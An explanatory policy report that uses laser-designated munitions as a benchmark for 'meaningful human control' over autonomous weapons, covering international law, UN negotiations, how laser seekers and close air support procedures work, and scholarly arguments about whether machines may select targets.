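# Laser-designated munitions as a model for human control over autonomous weapons

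## Guided weapons, autonomous weapons and the demand for human control

A laser-designated munition is a bomb, missile or shell that steers towards laser light reflected from its target. A person chooses the target and points the laser at it. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Governments, lawyers and campaigners have argued for more than a decade about which decisions people must still make when they use such a weapon. Laser designation is a useful comparison because the munition steers itself to a target that a person has chosen.

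In one hypothetical attack, a soldier on a ridge watches a truck pull up at a depot, concludes that it is carrying ammunition, and holds a laser on its side. An aircraft releases a bomb. The bomb's seeker, the sensor that guides it, detects the reflected light, and its fins steer the bomb to the truck. In a second attack, an officer sends an armed drone to a stretch of road to find and strike trucks of a certain type. Nobody has seen any particular truck. The drone flies along the road until its sensors detect a vehicle that matches the description, then fires.

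By October 2012, Britain's remotely piloted Reaper aircraft had released 52 laser-guided bombs and 293 Hellfire missiles over Afghanistan, and the government told Parliament that every use of those weapons depended on commands from the flight crew. Article 36's *Killer Robots*, a policy paper from April 2013, reprints that answer beside a passage from a 2011 doctrine note by the UK Ministry of Defence. The note describes an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for "a particular target type" and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who can then authorise an attack. It calls letting the aircraft fire on the basis of its own sensors "only a small technical step" from there. That may well be right technically, but most of the argument is about what else changes when an aircraft is allowed to do this.

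### Three tasks inside the word "targeting"

People use "targeting" for three different tasks: deciding what to attack, indicating that object to the weapon (this truck, not the one parked behind it), and steering the weapon there. In the attack from the ridge, the soldier decides what to attack and indicates it with the beam, and the bomb steers itself. A bomb that flies to map coordinates divides the work in much the same way, except that a person indicates the target by entering a position. With an old unguided bomb, the crew had to aim the whole aircraft, and nothing corrected the bomb's fall after release.

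The drone attack is harder to classify. The officer chose a type of truck and a stretch of road, but the drone selects the particular truck by matching its sensor readings to a stored description (a "target profile"), perhaps an hour after the officer last thought about the mission. Indication is no longer a separate human act. The match that selects the truck also gives the drone something to steer towards.

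Some cases fall in between. A person can mark a truck on a video screen and leave software to track it as it drives off, so a human starts indicating the target and a machine continues. Or software can propose a truck and a person can approve it, in which case it may be hard to tell, even for that person, whether the human or the software chose the target.

Armed forces handed one of these tasks, steering, to machines long ago. The dispute is about whether people can also hand over the other two, and what they would give up by doing so.

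Writers on autonomous weapons usually divide the process differently. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing paper by Heather Roff and Article 36's Richard Moyes, lists the "critical functions" as identifying targets, selecting them and applying force to them. This report keeps its own three tasks separate because that list does not separate out indication, the one job a laser designator does.

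### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition at the top of this section is functional, meaning that it depends on what a weapon does after activation and not on how intelligent the weapon is. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) point out in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that the US Department of Defense, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch all use versions of it. In September 2026 a UN expert group adopted a characterisation based on the same functions. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) examines that characterisation phrase by phrase.

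A definition of this kind covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, Israel's Harpy, which can circle over an assigned area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars, and arguably landmines. The British ministry used a much narrower definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction". No existing weapon can do that, so on the British definition the discussion would be premature. Amoroso and Tamburrini prefer the American wording, but only as a necessary condition, since it groups a rocket shield with a weapon that searches a landscape for targets. That seems right, because the functional definition identifies weapons in which a machine has taken over some of the decisions, but not which of those weapons should cause concern.

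### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Advocates of meaningful human control demand that people keep enough understanding of each attack, enough judgement over it and enough power to intervene in it. Article 36, a small British organisation that works on the legal control of weapons, made the phrase prominent. The organisation is named after the treaty article that requires states to review whether new weapons are legal.

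Article 36 wrote its 2013 paper in reply to the British government. In March of that year a defence minister, Lord Astor, had assured the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control", while the ministry's own doctrine note still held that an attack without human authorisation could be lawful. Article 36 argued that the minister's promise meant little as it stood. Nobody expects a weapon to be sent out without a human setting some parameters of its mission, so every weapon, including the drone on the road, is under human control in that minimal sense. Article 36 added the word "meaningful" to "human control" to exclude that sense.

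Article 36 also set out some of what meaningful human control requires. Operators and planners need information about the area, why a particular object has been suggested as a target, and what the weapon will do there. A human must start the attack by a positive action, and the people who weigh the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result. These requirements apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several objects, but in Article 36's view, control stops being meaningful once a weapon goes on to further attacks that each needed fresh consideration. In a later briefing for British members of parliament, Article 36 (2015) said that control must, at a minimum, involve more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to.

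Many governments liked the phrase "meaningful human control", partly because it left so much open. Amoroso and Tamburrini credit it with "constructive ambiguity", though two years earlier their *Filling the Empty Box* (2019) called the requirement "little more than an empty box". Roff and Moyes more or less agree with the earlier criticism. For them, "meaningful" mainly signals that governments still have to work out what kind of control is necessary.

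States that like the phrase can therefore disagree about nearly everything under it, including what people are supposed to control. *Considering how meaningful human control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, distinguishes control over weapon systems, over their critical functions, and over individual attacks. In the case of the drone on the road, an officer who has tested it thoroughly and confined it to ten kilometres of tarmac can fairly claim to control the weapon system. The officer has a much weaker claim to control each attack, because nobody considered this particular truck before the drone fired at it.

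Governments also disagree about whether the phrase would add anything to the law. Russia and the United States oppose new binding rules because they consider existing law sufficient, according to a Reuters report in ThePrint, while other governments see gaps in accountability because the law of war places duties on states and individuals, not machines. On the last day of the expert group's talks in September 2026, Turkey's delegate said for the record that the text's references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard and do not require "constant direct human control" at every phase of a weapon's use, according to the automatic transcript published by the United Nations.

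Some of the resistance to binding rules comes from states that are building these weapons and want to remain free to do so. The talks run by consensus, so one objector can block a text. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the parties gave themselves until 2028 to "elaborate" a possible accord but made no commitment to binding rules. The wording has also changed. Britain speaks of "context-appropriate human involvement", as UNA-UK's *New UK position on autonomous weapons* records, and the UN drafters tried "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Red Cross still uses the older phrase, which appears in the full title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement it issued during the November conference.

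### Three rules that any attack must meet

Three rules of international humanitarian law, which governs how parties to a war may fight, come up throughout this debate. The *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, a draft by UN experts, lists all three as conditions for using an autonomous weapon.

Distinction means that attackers may direct force only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian property. For example, they may attack an army truck full of shells, but not a truck of the same model that has been sold off and now delivers flour.

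Proportionality prohibits an attack if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no exact threshold for excessive harm. Article 36 calls this a moral judgement, on which legal scholars and governments differ. Striking the ammunition truck may be lawful on an empty road but unlawful beside a crowded market.

The rule of precautions in attack requires those who plan or decide on an attack to take constant care to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military (target verification), choose means and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if they turn out to be wrong. The rule's main written source is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that some states, including Turkey, have not joined.

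All three depend on facts about a particular place and time. How far an officer can settle them in advance for "trucks of this type" depends on how well the officer knows the road and what might turn up on it. Roff and Moyes go further and infer from Article 57 that the drafters expected humans to use their judgement attack by attack. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge a weakness in it. The law does not define in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins, so a government could try to describe a whole day of searching and striking as a single attack that a human considered that morning.

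According to the British doctrine note, an attack controlled by a machine would be "entirely legal" if the machine could properly assess distinction, proportionality and the other legal requirements. The roboticist Ronald Arkin, whose case Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise, hoped that machines would follow the law better than soldiers do. He argued that soldiers break the law out of fear, anger and frustration, which machines don't feel, and that engineers could program a machine to hold its fire more readily than a frightened human would. Arkin acknowledged "daunting problems", including building perception good enough to tell targets apart, and did not take success for granted.

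Article 36 answered that the ministry had misunderstood the rules by treating them as problems with a solution. It argued that the rules bind people who are free to break them, and that the law gets its force from people repeatedly choosing to comply. Arkin and Article 36 are partly addressing different questions. Arkin's position is a prediction about results, which field trials could support or undermine. Article 36's objection would stand even if the machine made fewer mistakes than soldiers do. The objection is more convincing for proportionality, where there may be no correct answer to compute, than for telling a tank from a bus, where there plainly is one.

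### Learned systems

Much of the current worry concerns software that is trained on examples instead of programmed with hand-written rules. An engineer writing rules by hand spells out the conditions, such as "if a radar signal has this frequency and this pulse pattern, steer towards it". To build a learned system, engineers collect examples, say many thousands of pictures labelled "tank" or "not tank", and run a training procedure that adjusts the system's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its answers agree with the labels. Those numbers determine how the system classifies new pictures, but no engineer chose them one by one and nobody can read them as a list of conditions. Engineers can test the system on new pictures and count its errors, but they often can't say what in a picture produced the answer. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that tests with deliberately misleading inputs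 have exposed mistakes that a human operator would easily catch.

How predictable a weapon is depends on its surroundings as well as on whether its rules were hand-written or learned. Even a rule that its author fully understands can fail in a crowded street. Learning and autonomy are also separate properties. The Harpy is a relatively simple machine that selects its own radar targets, whereas a learned system might only keep a missile pointed at a truck that a person has marked. But learning does make it harder to foresee or explain why a weapon targets one object and not another. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) objected for this sort of reason when the UN drafters deleted a passage on keeping a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using it.

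### Using the laser as a test

This report uses the term "designator analogy" for the comparison between such weapons and the soldier on the ridge. No army or court has a doctrine by that name, and most writers who make the same distinction contrast a target that a person selected with one that the weapon selects.

The model is useful for checking claims about human control, which tend to be vague. A government might say, for example, that a human authorises every mission. For the attack from the ridge, an investigator could identify who singled out the truck, when they did it, and what physical act linked their choice to the bomb. The investigator can then look for the same things in the other attack, starting with whether anybody singled out this truck or only its type. If an operator approved a truck that software had put on the screen, the investigator can ask what the operator knew about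 it apart from the software's suggestion. If a person marked the truck and a program has been following it since, the investigator can also ask whether it is still the same truck.

Laser designation does not guarantee good judgement, since the soldier with the laser may be wrong about the ammunition and the bomb will still follow the light. Whether an existing weapon should set the standard is also open to doubt. Roff and Moyes leave open how far current practice should shape expectations for the future, given that people's control over existing weapons is limited too. The standard could also be too strict for some weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept looser supervision for a system like Iron Dome, as long as a human can still override it.

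## How a laser-designated weapon reaches its target

The attack from the ridge used semi-active laser guidance, called "semi-active" because the bomb does not supply the light itself. The device that produces the beam is called a designator, and so is the person holding it.

The soldier first has to identify the truck and decide whether to attack it. The soldier then puts the crosshairs of the designator's telescopic sight on a chosen point, such as the middle of the truck's side, and switches the laser on. The driver doesn't notice the light because it is infrared. The laser flashes in rapid pulses whose timing forms a code, and before the attack somebody has set the same three- or four-digit number in the designator and the bomb.

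The aircraft releases the bomb from a position where it can reach the truck with modest corrections. Laser light scatters off the truck, and some of it enters the seeker in the bomb's nose. The seeker's electronics check the timing of the pulses and reject light with any other code. The accepted light falls on a detector divided into parts, typically four. If the spot is straight ahead, all the parts receive the same amount of light. An imbalance shows which way the spot lies, and the fins turn the bomb until the readings are equal again. This repeats until impact, while the soldier keeps the crosshairs on the truck.

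The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Laser Designation Operations* (1999), list six conditions for success, none of which concerns what object the laser spot is on. The air must be clear enough, and nothing may block the line from designator to target or from target to weapon. The weapon must approach from a side where it can detect the reflected laser light. The operator must switch the beam on at the right moment and for long enough, the designator and weapon codes must match, and the aircraft must release the weapon within range of the target.

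### What the seeker detects

The seeker matches only the laser's code. It has no stored picture of a truck, no list of shapes, and no record of which object the soldier chose. The bomb would therefore turn towards a barn if the soldier swung the beam onto it, and it would hit the empty parking place if the truck drove away while the beam stayed where it was.

Operators sometimes take advantage of the fact that the weapon follows the laser spot. A tunnel mouth reflects almost no laser light, so the Joint Chiefs of Staff suggest aiming the laser slightly above the opening, and the bomb strikes there. A helicopter crew can also launch several Hellfire missiles at different vehicles with one code and one designator, at least eight seconds apart. The operator marks the first vehicle until the first missile hits it, then moves the spot smoothly to the second vehicle for the next missile, which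 may already be in the air and needs no new instruction.

Some aircraft carry a laser spot tracker, a sensor that shows the crew where a coded spot lies. When it finds one, the pilot calls "spot" on the radio. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the call means that the sensor has identified "a source of laser energy which may be the designated target". The wording is deliberately tentative, and their manual repeatedly warns crews not to rely on the tracker alone to verify a target, because it can lock on to the wrong light. Even when it locks on to the right light, the tracker shows only where that light is coming from.

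### A worked example

A laser beam widens as it travels, and the width of the spot is roughly the spread of the beam multiplied by the distance. Engineers measure the spread in milliradians. One milliradian, about a seventeenth of a degree, widens the beam by one metre for every kilometre it travels.

Suppose the beam spreads by 0.2 milliradians and the soldier is 10 kilometres from the truck:

0.0002 × 10,000 metres = 2 metres

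If the side of the truck is 7 metres long and 2.5 metres high, a 2-metre spot fits on it and covers about 3 of its 17.5 square metres. That is well within the Joint Chiefs of Staff's planning rule that a spot should ideally cover no more than half the target's surface. A beam with a spread of one milliradian would make a spot 10 metres wide at the same distance, and most of its light would miss the truck.

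Now suppose the truck drives off at 15 metres a second (54 kilometres an hour) just as the aircraft releases the bomb, which will take 20 seconds to arrive:

15 metres per second × 20 seconds = 300 metres

A weapon sent to the truck's old coordinates lands 300 metres behind it. The laser-guided bomb can still hit the truck, because the soldier has kept the crosshairs on it and the laser spot has moved with it. If the soldier stops turning the designator for one second, the truck moves 15 metres, about twice its length, and the spot falls on bare road.

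The weapon must also come close enough for its seeker to detect the laser spot. This matters a good deal for Copperhead, a laser-guided artillery shell, because it is fired from far away and takes time to arrive. To hit a moving vehicle, the observer estimates its speed and direction, predicts where it will be, and calls for fire at that point. Gunners use an oval map template to show where the shell can manoeuvre well enough to hit. The chance of a hit is 50 per cent at the edge of the oval and substantially higher near the predicted point. The observer's prediction can be somewhat wrong because the laser guidance corrects the remaining error.

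### When several people share the attack

In practice, several people may share the work that the soldier on the ridge seemed to do alone, especially when aircraft attack close to friendly troops. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Close Air Support* (2014) gives the authority and responsibility for using any weapon to the supported commander, whose ground forces the aircraft is helping. For a specific engagement, this commander delegates the power to clear a weapon's release to a controller specially trained to direct aircraft. The controller may hold the laser, or a separate operator may hold it elsewhere. The aircrew flies the attack and releases the weapon.

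Before the attack, the controller gives the aircrew a standard briefing on what the target is, where it is, how far away the nearest friendly troops are, who will operate the laser and which code they will use. The aircrew reads back the target's location and elevation and any restrictions. Ground crews set the code on most laser-guided bombs before take-off and nobody can change it in the air, so the operator has to set the laser to the bomb's code. A helicopter crew can change a Hellfire missile's code from the cockpit.

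The controller says "continue" to let the aircraft keep approaching without permission to release, and "cleared hot" to give that permission. "Abort" ends the attack before release. The aircrew uses separate calls to direct the laser operator. "Ten seconds" means to get ready, "laser on" means to mark the target immediately, and "terminate" means to switch off the laser. If the operator is elsewhere, the controller relays these calls, which adds another possible source of error in the last half-minute.

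The aircrew can release a laser-guided bomb without ever seeing the target, as long as they release it into a region from which the seeker should detect the laser spot. They then rely on whoever is aiming the laser to keep it on the target. In some forms of control, the controller doesn't have to see the target either and can work from an observer's current information. The person aiming the laser may then be the only one looking at the target, and everyone else depends on what that person reports.

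For this reason the Joint Chiefs of Staff require "correlation" in every close air support attack, meaning that the controller must confirm that the aircrew and anyone else contributing have found the correct target or mark. This check can reveal that two people mean different trucks, but it is much less likely to reveal that the soldier was mistaken about the ammunition, because the others may have no independent view of the depot.

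### Moving or stopping the beam after release

After the bomb is released, the laser operator can still influence where it lands. If a vehicle drives behind a building, the operator can hold the laser spot on a nearby point until the vehicle reappears, or hand over to a colleague who can see it. The operator can also move the spot to another target nearby. If the weapon has already locked on, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise moving the spot slowly and without interrupting the beam, and they warn that any movement may make the attack fail.

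How late this still works depends on the weapon, but some simple mechanics explain why it has to be early. To shift its point of impact sideways by a distance *d* in the remaining time *t*, a weapon with constant sideways acceleration needs:

*a* = 2*d* / *t*²

Moving the impact point 100 metres with 20 seconds left takes an acceleration of half a metre per second squared, which is a gentle turn. Halving the time left quadruples the acceleration required, so it takes 2 metres per second squared with 10 seconds left and 8 with 5 seconds left, which is slightly less than gravity. With 2 seconds left it takes 50, about five times gravity. An unpowered bomb also loses speed when it turns, so a soldier who sees a family walk up to the truck two seconds before impact can probably do nothing to save them.

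Switching the laser off doesn't cancel the attack. Without a spot to follow, an ordinary laser-guided bomb continues on a ballistic path, the path of a falling object that nobody is steering. The Joint Chiefs of Staff point out that this may put friendly troops in more danger if they are between the point of release and the target. Other weapons behave differently:

- A Paveway III, a later type of laser-guided bomb for low-level attacks, keeps flying level if it detects no laser light after a proper release, and passes beyond the target.
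- A laser-guided Maverick missile that loses the spot flies up and over the target, and its warhead does not explode.

Cutting the beam therefore comes fairly close to calling off a Maverick strike, but with the bombs it mainly changes where the explosion happens.

In some attacks the operator doesn't switch the laser on until the bomb is in the air. The older Paveway II turns towards the laser spot as soon as it detects one, so in a low-level attack an early beam makes the bomb dive too soon and land short. The operator therefore waits until roughly the last eight to ten seconds of the bomb's flight. Some missiles also allow lock-on after launch, where the seeker finds the spot only in flight. In both cases people have already chosen the target, but the crew can release the weapon before anyone has pointed a laser at it.

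Crews can also use a formal procedure, the post-launch abort, to steer a weapon away to a point that the commander approved before the attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call the procedure a last resort and note that weapons in close air support typically fly for less than 30 seconds, so the decision must come very early. They name the Hellfire as a suitable weapon and advise against trying an abort with a Paveway II. They also tell staff not to present the procedure to decision-makers as a viable way to reduce collateral damage. With most laser-guided bombs, then, crews can realistically meet the legal duty to call off a mistaken attack only if someone discovers the mistake before release.

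### How the spot can mislead the weapon

The simplest failure is spill, in which the spot is larger than the target, or slips partly off it, and some of the light lands on other things. Light that passes over the target can land far behind it. If the laser is on a ridge 200 metres above a plain and 10 kilometres from a 3-metre-high truck, light that just clears the truck's roof reaches the ground about 150 metres beyond it.

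Laser light that spills past the target can misdirect the bomb because seekers lock on to the strongest return with the right code, and surfaces differ greatly in how much light they reflect. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give reflectivities of 2 to 30 per cent for dirty olive-drab metal and 55 to 90 per cent for brick. Suppose three quarters of the beam falls on an army truck that reflects 10 per cent, and the other quarter falls on a brick wall that reflects 60 per cent. The wall then returns twice as much light as the truck, and the bomb may well steer towards the wall even though most of the beam is on the truck.

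Shape and angle can also hide the spot. Glass and bare metal act like mirrors, reflecting the light in a narrow beam that may miss the seeker. If an aircraft marks its own target and then turns away, the spot can move to a side of the target facing away from the bomb.

Smoke, dust and cloud weaken the beam and scatter some of its light back towards the weapon. A seeker can then lock on to a patch of lit dust instead of the target, or occasionally on to the designator itself, which sends the bomb towards the soldier operating it. Under US doctrine, aircrews should therefore avoid attacking from within 10 degrees of either side of the line between the target and a ground designator. This reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because sensors have also picked up scattered light from outside that zone. A bomb that falls through low cloud can detect the laser spot only after it comes out underneath,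 when it has little time left to correct its path, so the crew must have dropped it accurately.

An unsteady hand or a vibrating aircraft makes the laser spot jump about. A wobble of 0.1 milliradians moves the spot by one metre at 10 kilometres and by two metres at 20. The sight can also be out of line with the laser, so that the soldier sees the crosshairs on the truck while the invisible spot is somewhere else. With some ground designators, soldiers can't check the alignment in the field.

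The seeker ignores a beam with the wrong code, so the effect is the same as having no beam. A shared code can be worse, because if two nearby teams use the same one, a bomb meant for one target may follow the other team's spot. Headquarters therefore allocate codes to units in blocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also discourage pointing two designators at one target on the same code. The second beam provides a backup if the first fails, but it can draw the weapon to the wrong place.

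### Accuracy since Vietnam

The electronics company Texas Instruments began work on laser-guided bombs in 1964. Its first model, the BOLT-117, was an ordinary 340-kilogram bomb with a seeker on the nose and movable fins. Each fin could only be straight or fully turned, a crude control system that kept the electronics simple and cheap. US forces first used laser-guided weapons in combat during the Vietnam War.

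Of about 28,000 laser-guided bombs dropped in the Vietnam War, nearly half scored direct hits. The success rate usually cited for unguided bombs is 5.5 per cent, but that rate is per mission, and aircraft usually dropped many bombs on each mission, so the difference per bomb was probably even larger. The best-known case is the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam, which survived hundreds of attacks from 1965 onwards until American aircraft brought it down with laser-guided bombs in 1972. A bridge is about the easiest target for this kind of weapon because it is large, does not move, and is unlikely to be mistaken for another bridge.

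Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, compares Second World War bombing with modern guided weapons in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany landed more than 3,300 feet (about a kilometre) from their targets, and commanders sent up to 1,000 bombers at a time to make a hit likely. Guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. That figure covers guided weapons of every kind, and better aircraft and navigation account for some of the improvement. It also measures the distance from the chosen aimpoint, so a bomb that hits its aimpoint counts as accurate even if the aimpoint was the wrong house.

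Work classifies laser-guided bombs as "fire-and-forget" weapons, which home in on targets or aimpoints that human operators have selected. Human operators do select the target of a laser-guided bomb. The term "fire-and-forget" fits an aircraft crew that drops the bomb and leaves while a soldier on the ground aims the laser, but the soldier must keep the beam on the target until the bomb lands.

### Weapons that fly to coordinates

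During the 1991 Gulf War, US forces also used weapons guided by satellite navigation. The crew enters the target's position and elevation, and after release the weapon tracks its own position and steers toward those coordinates. No one has to point a laser at the target or even see it while the weapon is in flight, so smoke and cloud don't interfere with the guidance. One aircraft can attack several stationary targets in a single pass. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that these weapons can be more accurate than laser-guided ones if the coordinates are good enough.

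Most failures of satellite-guided weapons come from the coordinates. If someone measures the position badly, types it in wrongly or takes it from a map that uses a different reference grid, the weapon will fly precisely to the wrong place. A weapon with satellite guidance alone will also miss if the target moves after its position is fixed, as with the truck, which it would miss by 300 metres. Some newer bombs fly towards coordinates first, then follow a laser spot if an operator provides one.

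A person indicates the target for both laser-guided weapons and those guided by coordinates alone. The soldier on the ridge keeps the laser on the truck until the bomb hits it, whereas a person supplying coordinates finishes before the weapon is released. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that the crew may be unable to redirect a coordinate-guided weapon after release.

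## What kind of human control designation provides

Laser designation gives people more control than entering coordinates does, because it combines six features:

- The person marks one object.
- The mark fixes when and where the attack happens.
- The person must keep up the mark until impact.
- The person can withdraw the mark.
- Investigators can find out afterwards who made the mark.
- The weapon's remaining task involves no choice between targets.

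Some of the human control that designation provides comes from how the laser light and the seeker work, so no army could remove it by issuing new orders. Some exists only because armed forces write procedures and train people to follow them.

### Physics and procedure

The time and place of the attack depend most directly on the bomb's short flight and limited glide range, so the soldier designating the target knows roughly when and where it will explode. Autonomous weapons start attacks themselves. The ICRC points out in *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* that this leaves their users unsure, to varying degrees, "exactly when, where and/or why" an attack will take place.

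The laser also has to stay on the target for a physical reason, since the seeker can't steer towards light that isn't there, but physics doesn't require a person to keep it there. A laser on a motorised mount under software control would guide the bomb just as well, provided its pulses had the right code.

A laser only puts a spot somewhere, so marking a single object also takes a soldier to keep the spot on it. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, accordingly group laser-guided bombs with satellite-guided ones as weapons that go to a location in space. They separate both from weapons that home on a target's own signature, such as its heat or noise.

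Withdrawing the laser mark gives people less control than it seems to, because an ordinary laser-guided bomb keeps falling after the laser is turned off. People can reliably stop an attack only before the bomb is released, by withdrawing permission over the radio. Even a perfect way to stop the bomb after release would provide little control on its own. According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force*, most participants in the debate agree that control should mean more than the chance to abort an attack at the final moment.

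After a strike, identifying who marked the target depends entirely on procedure, because anybody can set the laser's code. Investigators can find the soldier only because the briefing to the aircrew names the laser operator and headquarters allocates codes to units. Without records of either, an army would hit its targets just as often, but nobody could establish who had marked them.

At least one air force has had missiles modified to get these features. Amoroso and Tamburrini recount that an early version of Britain's Brimstone missile could be used only in a mode where it found its own targets. This was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so the Royal Air Force had its missiles changed to let a person select the target with a laser. The manufacturer advertised the result as "a man-in-the-loop capability". This shows what commanders would accept in one war, and other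 commanders might accept the older missile against, say, a column of tanks in a desert.

### The argument in four steps

These features support an argument about autonomous weapons:

1. Human judgement must bear on the thing actually attacked.
2. Designation makes it do so.
3. Correcting the weapon's path adds no new choice of target.
4. So automating guidance is compatible with human control, and automating selection needs a separate justification.

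The conclusion is only that decades of bombs steering themselves have not settled whether a weapon may ever select its own targets. Scharre and Horowitz worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) makes a similar distinction with a self-driving car. The car stops, changes lanes and perhaps picks the route, while a person chooses the destination. A homing missile likewise manoeuvres by itself towards a target that people chose. On this view, the task an automated weapon performs matters much more than how clever it is.

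The first premise is a claim about what ought to happen. The law on attacks is its main support, and opponents reply that limits set in advance are enough.

A different objection to the last step comes from *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to the philosopher Robert Sparrow. As Amoroso and Tamburrini summarise his view, Sparrow holds that even in war people must acknowledge the personhood of those they kill, and that this relationship is missing when a machine decides to attack. *Robots and Respect* argues that the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and widely accepted ones is illusory, and so can't support a moral distinction. If this is right, automated selection needs no separate justification on grounds of respect. But the four-step argument depends on whether anyone has judged the target, not on the attitude that an attack expresses. A soldier who despises the truck's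 driver may still have checked carefully that the truck is carrying ammunition.

### Does the judgement reach the target?

Designation connects where the soldier points to where the bomb lands. The second premise is stronger, because it requires that designation connect somebody's *judgement* to the thing attacked.

A definition by Johannes Himmelreich, which Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, helps to show how strong the connection is. Somebody controls whether an outcome happens if there is an order they can give that meets two conditions in all relevantly similar situations:

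- If they give the order, the outcome happens.
- If they don't give it, the outcome doesn't happen.

Suppose the outcome is "that truck is destroyed". A commander who can order the attack from the ridge comes close to meeting both conditions. If the truck drives 300 metres or an identical truck parks beside it, the soldier keeps the crosshairs on the right one, and there is no attack without the order. The officer who sends the drone has much less control over that outcome, because the truck may not be on the road or the drone may find another one first. But if the outcome is "a truck of that type on that road is destroyed", the officer may have about as much control as the commander. Himmelreich's definition therefore can't settle the dispute until someone specifies which outcome people must control. The first premise specifies it by requiring judgement about the particular thing attacked.

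The connection between the operator's judgement and the target can fail if a misaligned sight puts the invisible spot on the wrong object. It can also fail if the operator doesn't properly judge what the target is. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, contrasts slow, deliberate reasoning with the fast, automatic kind that people fall back on under stress. People reasoning automatically suppress doubt, invent causes and ignore missing evidence. One of Sharkey's examples closely resembles the scene at the depot. An observer sees people loading rakes onto a truck and mistakes the rakes for rifles, an error that accurate laser guidance would not correct.

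Designation doesn't rule out attacks on a whole category of objects. If the soldier is ordered to mark any truck of a certain model, the soldier does the same matching as the drone, and the laser adds precision but no judgement about what the truck is carrying. The soldier does at least see a particular truck in its surroundings and, depending on the soldier and the orders, may notice sacks of flour being unloaded.

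So the second premise needs a condition. Designation applies human judgement to the thing attacked if someone has made a judgement about that thing and the beam is on it.

### Does the seeker choose?

The seeker selects a target in a literal sense, because it follows the strongest patch of correctly coded light. If that patch is on a brick wall that nobody chose as a target, the bomb may hit the wall.

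When a bomb misses the truck a person picked out and hits something else, the failure is serious, but everyone can recognise it because the strike can be compared with that person's choice. When the drone strikes a flour truck of the right model, it has done what its makers designed it to do, and nobody had chosen an individual truck to compare the strike with. Sparrow captures this difference in a definition that Amoroso and Tamburrini quote, which counts a weapon as autonomous if some uncertainty remains about what it will attack, and why, "even when it is functioning perfectly". Amoroso and Tamburrini object that Sparrow also requires the weapon to be "sufficiently complex", which is hard to measure. But the test of perfect functioning doesn't depend on that phrase, and it distinguishes the two attacks well.

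US policy classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is intended to engage only targets that a human operator has selected. Writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Gubrud (2015) asks how the operator is supposed to specify them, whether by name, type, location or behaviour. A weapon that has to find a selected target with its own sensors must still decide whether an object it detects is that target. An anti-ship missile, for example, compares radar and infrared signals with a database and scores the match. Engineers can set the required score high, but they can't demand certainty, because the missile would then never hit anything. A missile that appears only to be correcting its path may therefore be deciding which ship to sink.

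Scharre and Horowitz debated this with Gubrud and preferred to reserve the word "decision" for what the human does, partly to avoid unclear questions about machine intelligence and free will. That usage is reasonable, but it doesn't reduce the risk that the missile will pick the wrong ship. Gubrud goes further and would call any weapon autonomous once it operates without further human intervention, even if it does exactly what its user intended.

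His objection has little force against the laser-guided bomb. While the bomb is falling, the soldier keeps the crosshairs on the same truck, and the seeker only works out the direction to the laser spot. The anti-ship missile has to recognise the target as well as work out its direction. The third premise is therefore true of laser guidance but not of guidance in general, so the conclusion should be only that automating guidance is compatible with human control as long as the machine doesn't also have to recognise the target.

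### What the accounts of human control require

Sharkey's guidelines rank weapons by who picks the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, use a slightly modified version of the scale:

1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests several targets and a human chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack.
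4. Software selects and attacks, but a human supervises and can override it.
5. Software selects and attacks without further human involvement.

An attack with a laser designator is at level 1. Amoroso and Tamburrini also put most fire-and-forget weapons at level 1, because they lock on to targets people have already selected. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default for all weapons, allow levels 3 and 4 only as exceptions that states have agreed internationally, and treat level 5 as incompatible with meaningful human control. Sharkey rejects levels 3, 4 and 5 altogether.

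Sharkey's level 1 also requires the human to deliberate about the target, have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the area, be able to react to changes, and have a means of rapidly suspending the attack. An ordinary laser-guided bomb doesn't meet the last condition after the aircraft releases it, so either that condition is too strict or laser designation provides less control than people assume.

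Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, think such conditions are too strict. They were responding to an earlier statement by Sharkey's organisation, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, that made much the same demands. They point out that a thrown rock can't be called back, and that people have used weapons without a live view of the target since at least the catapult.

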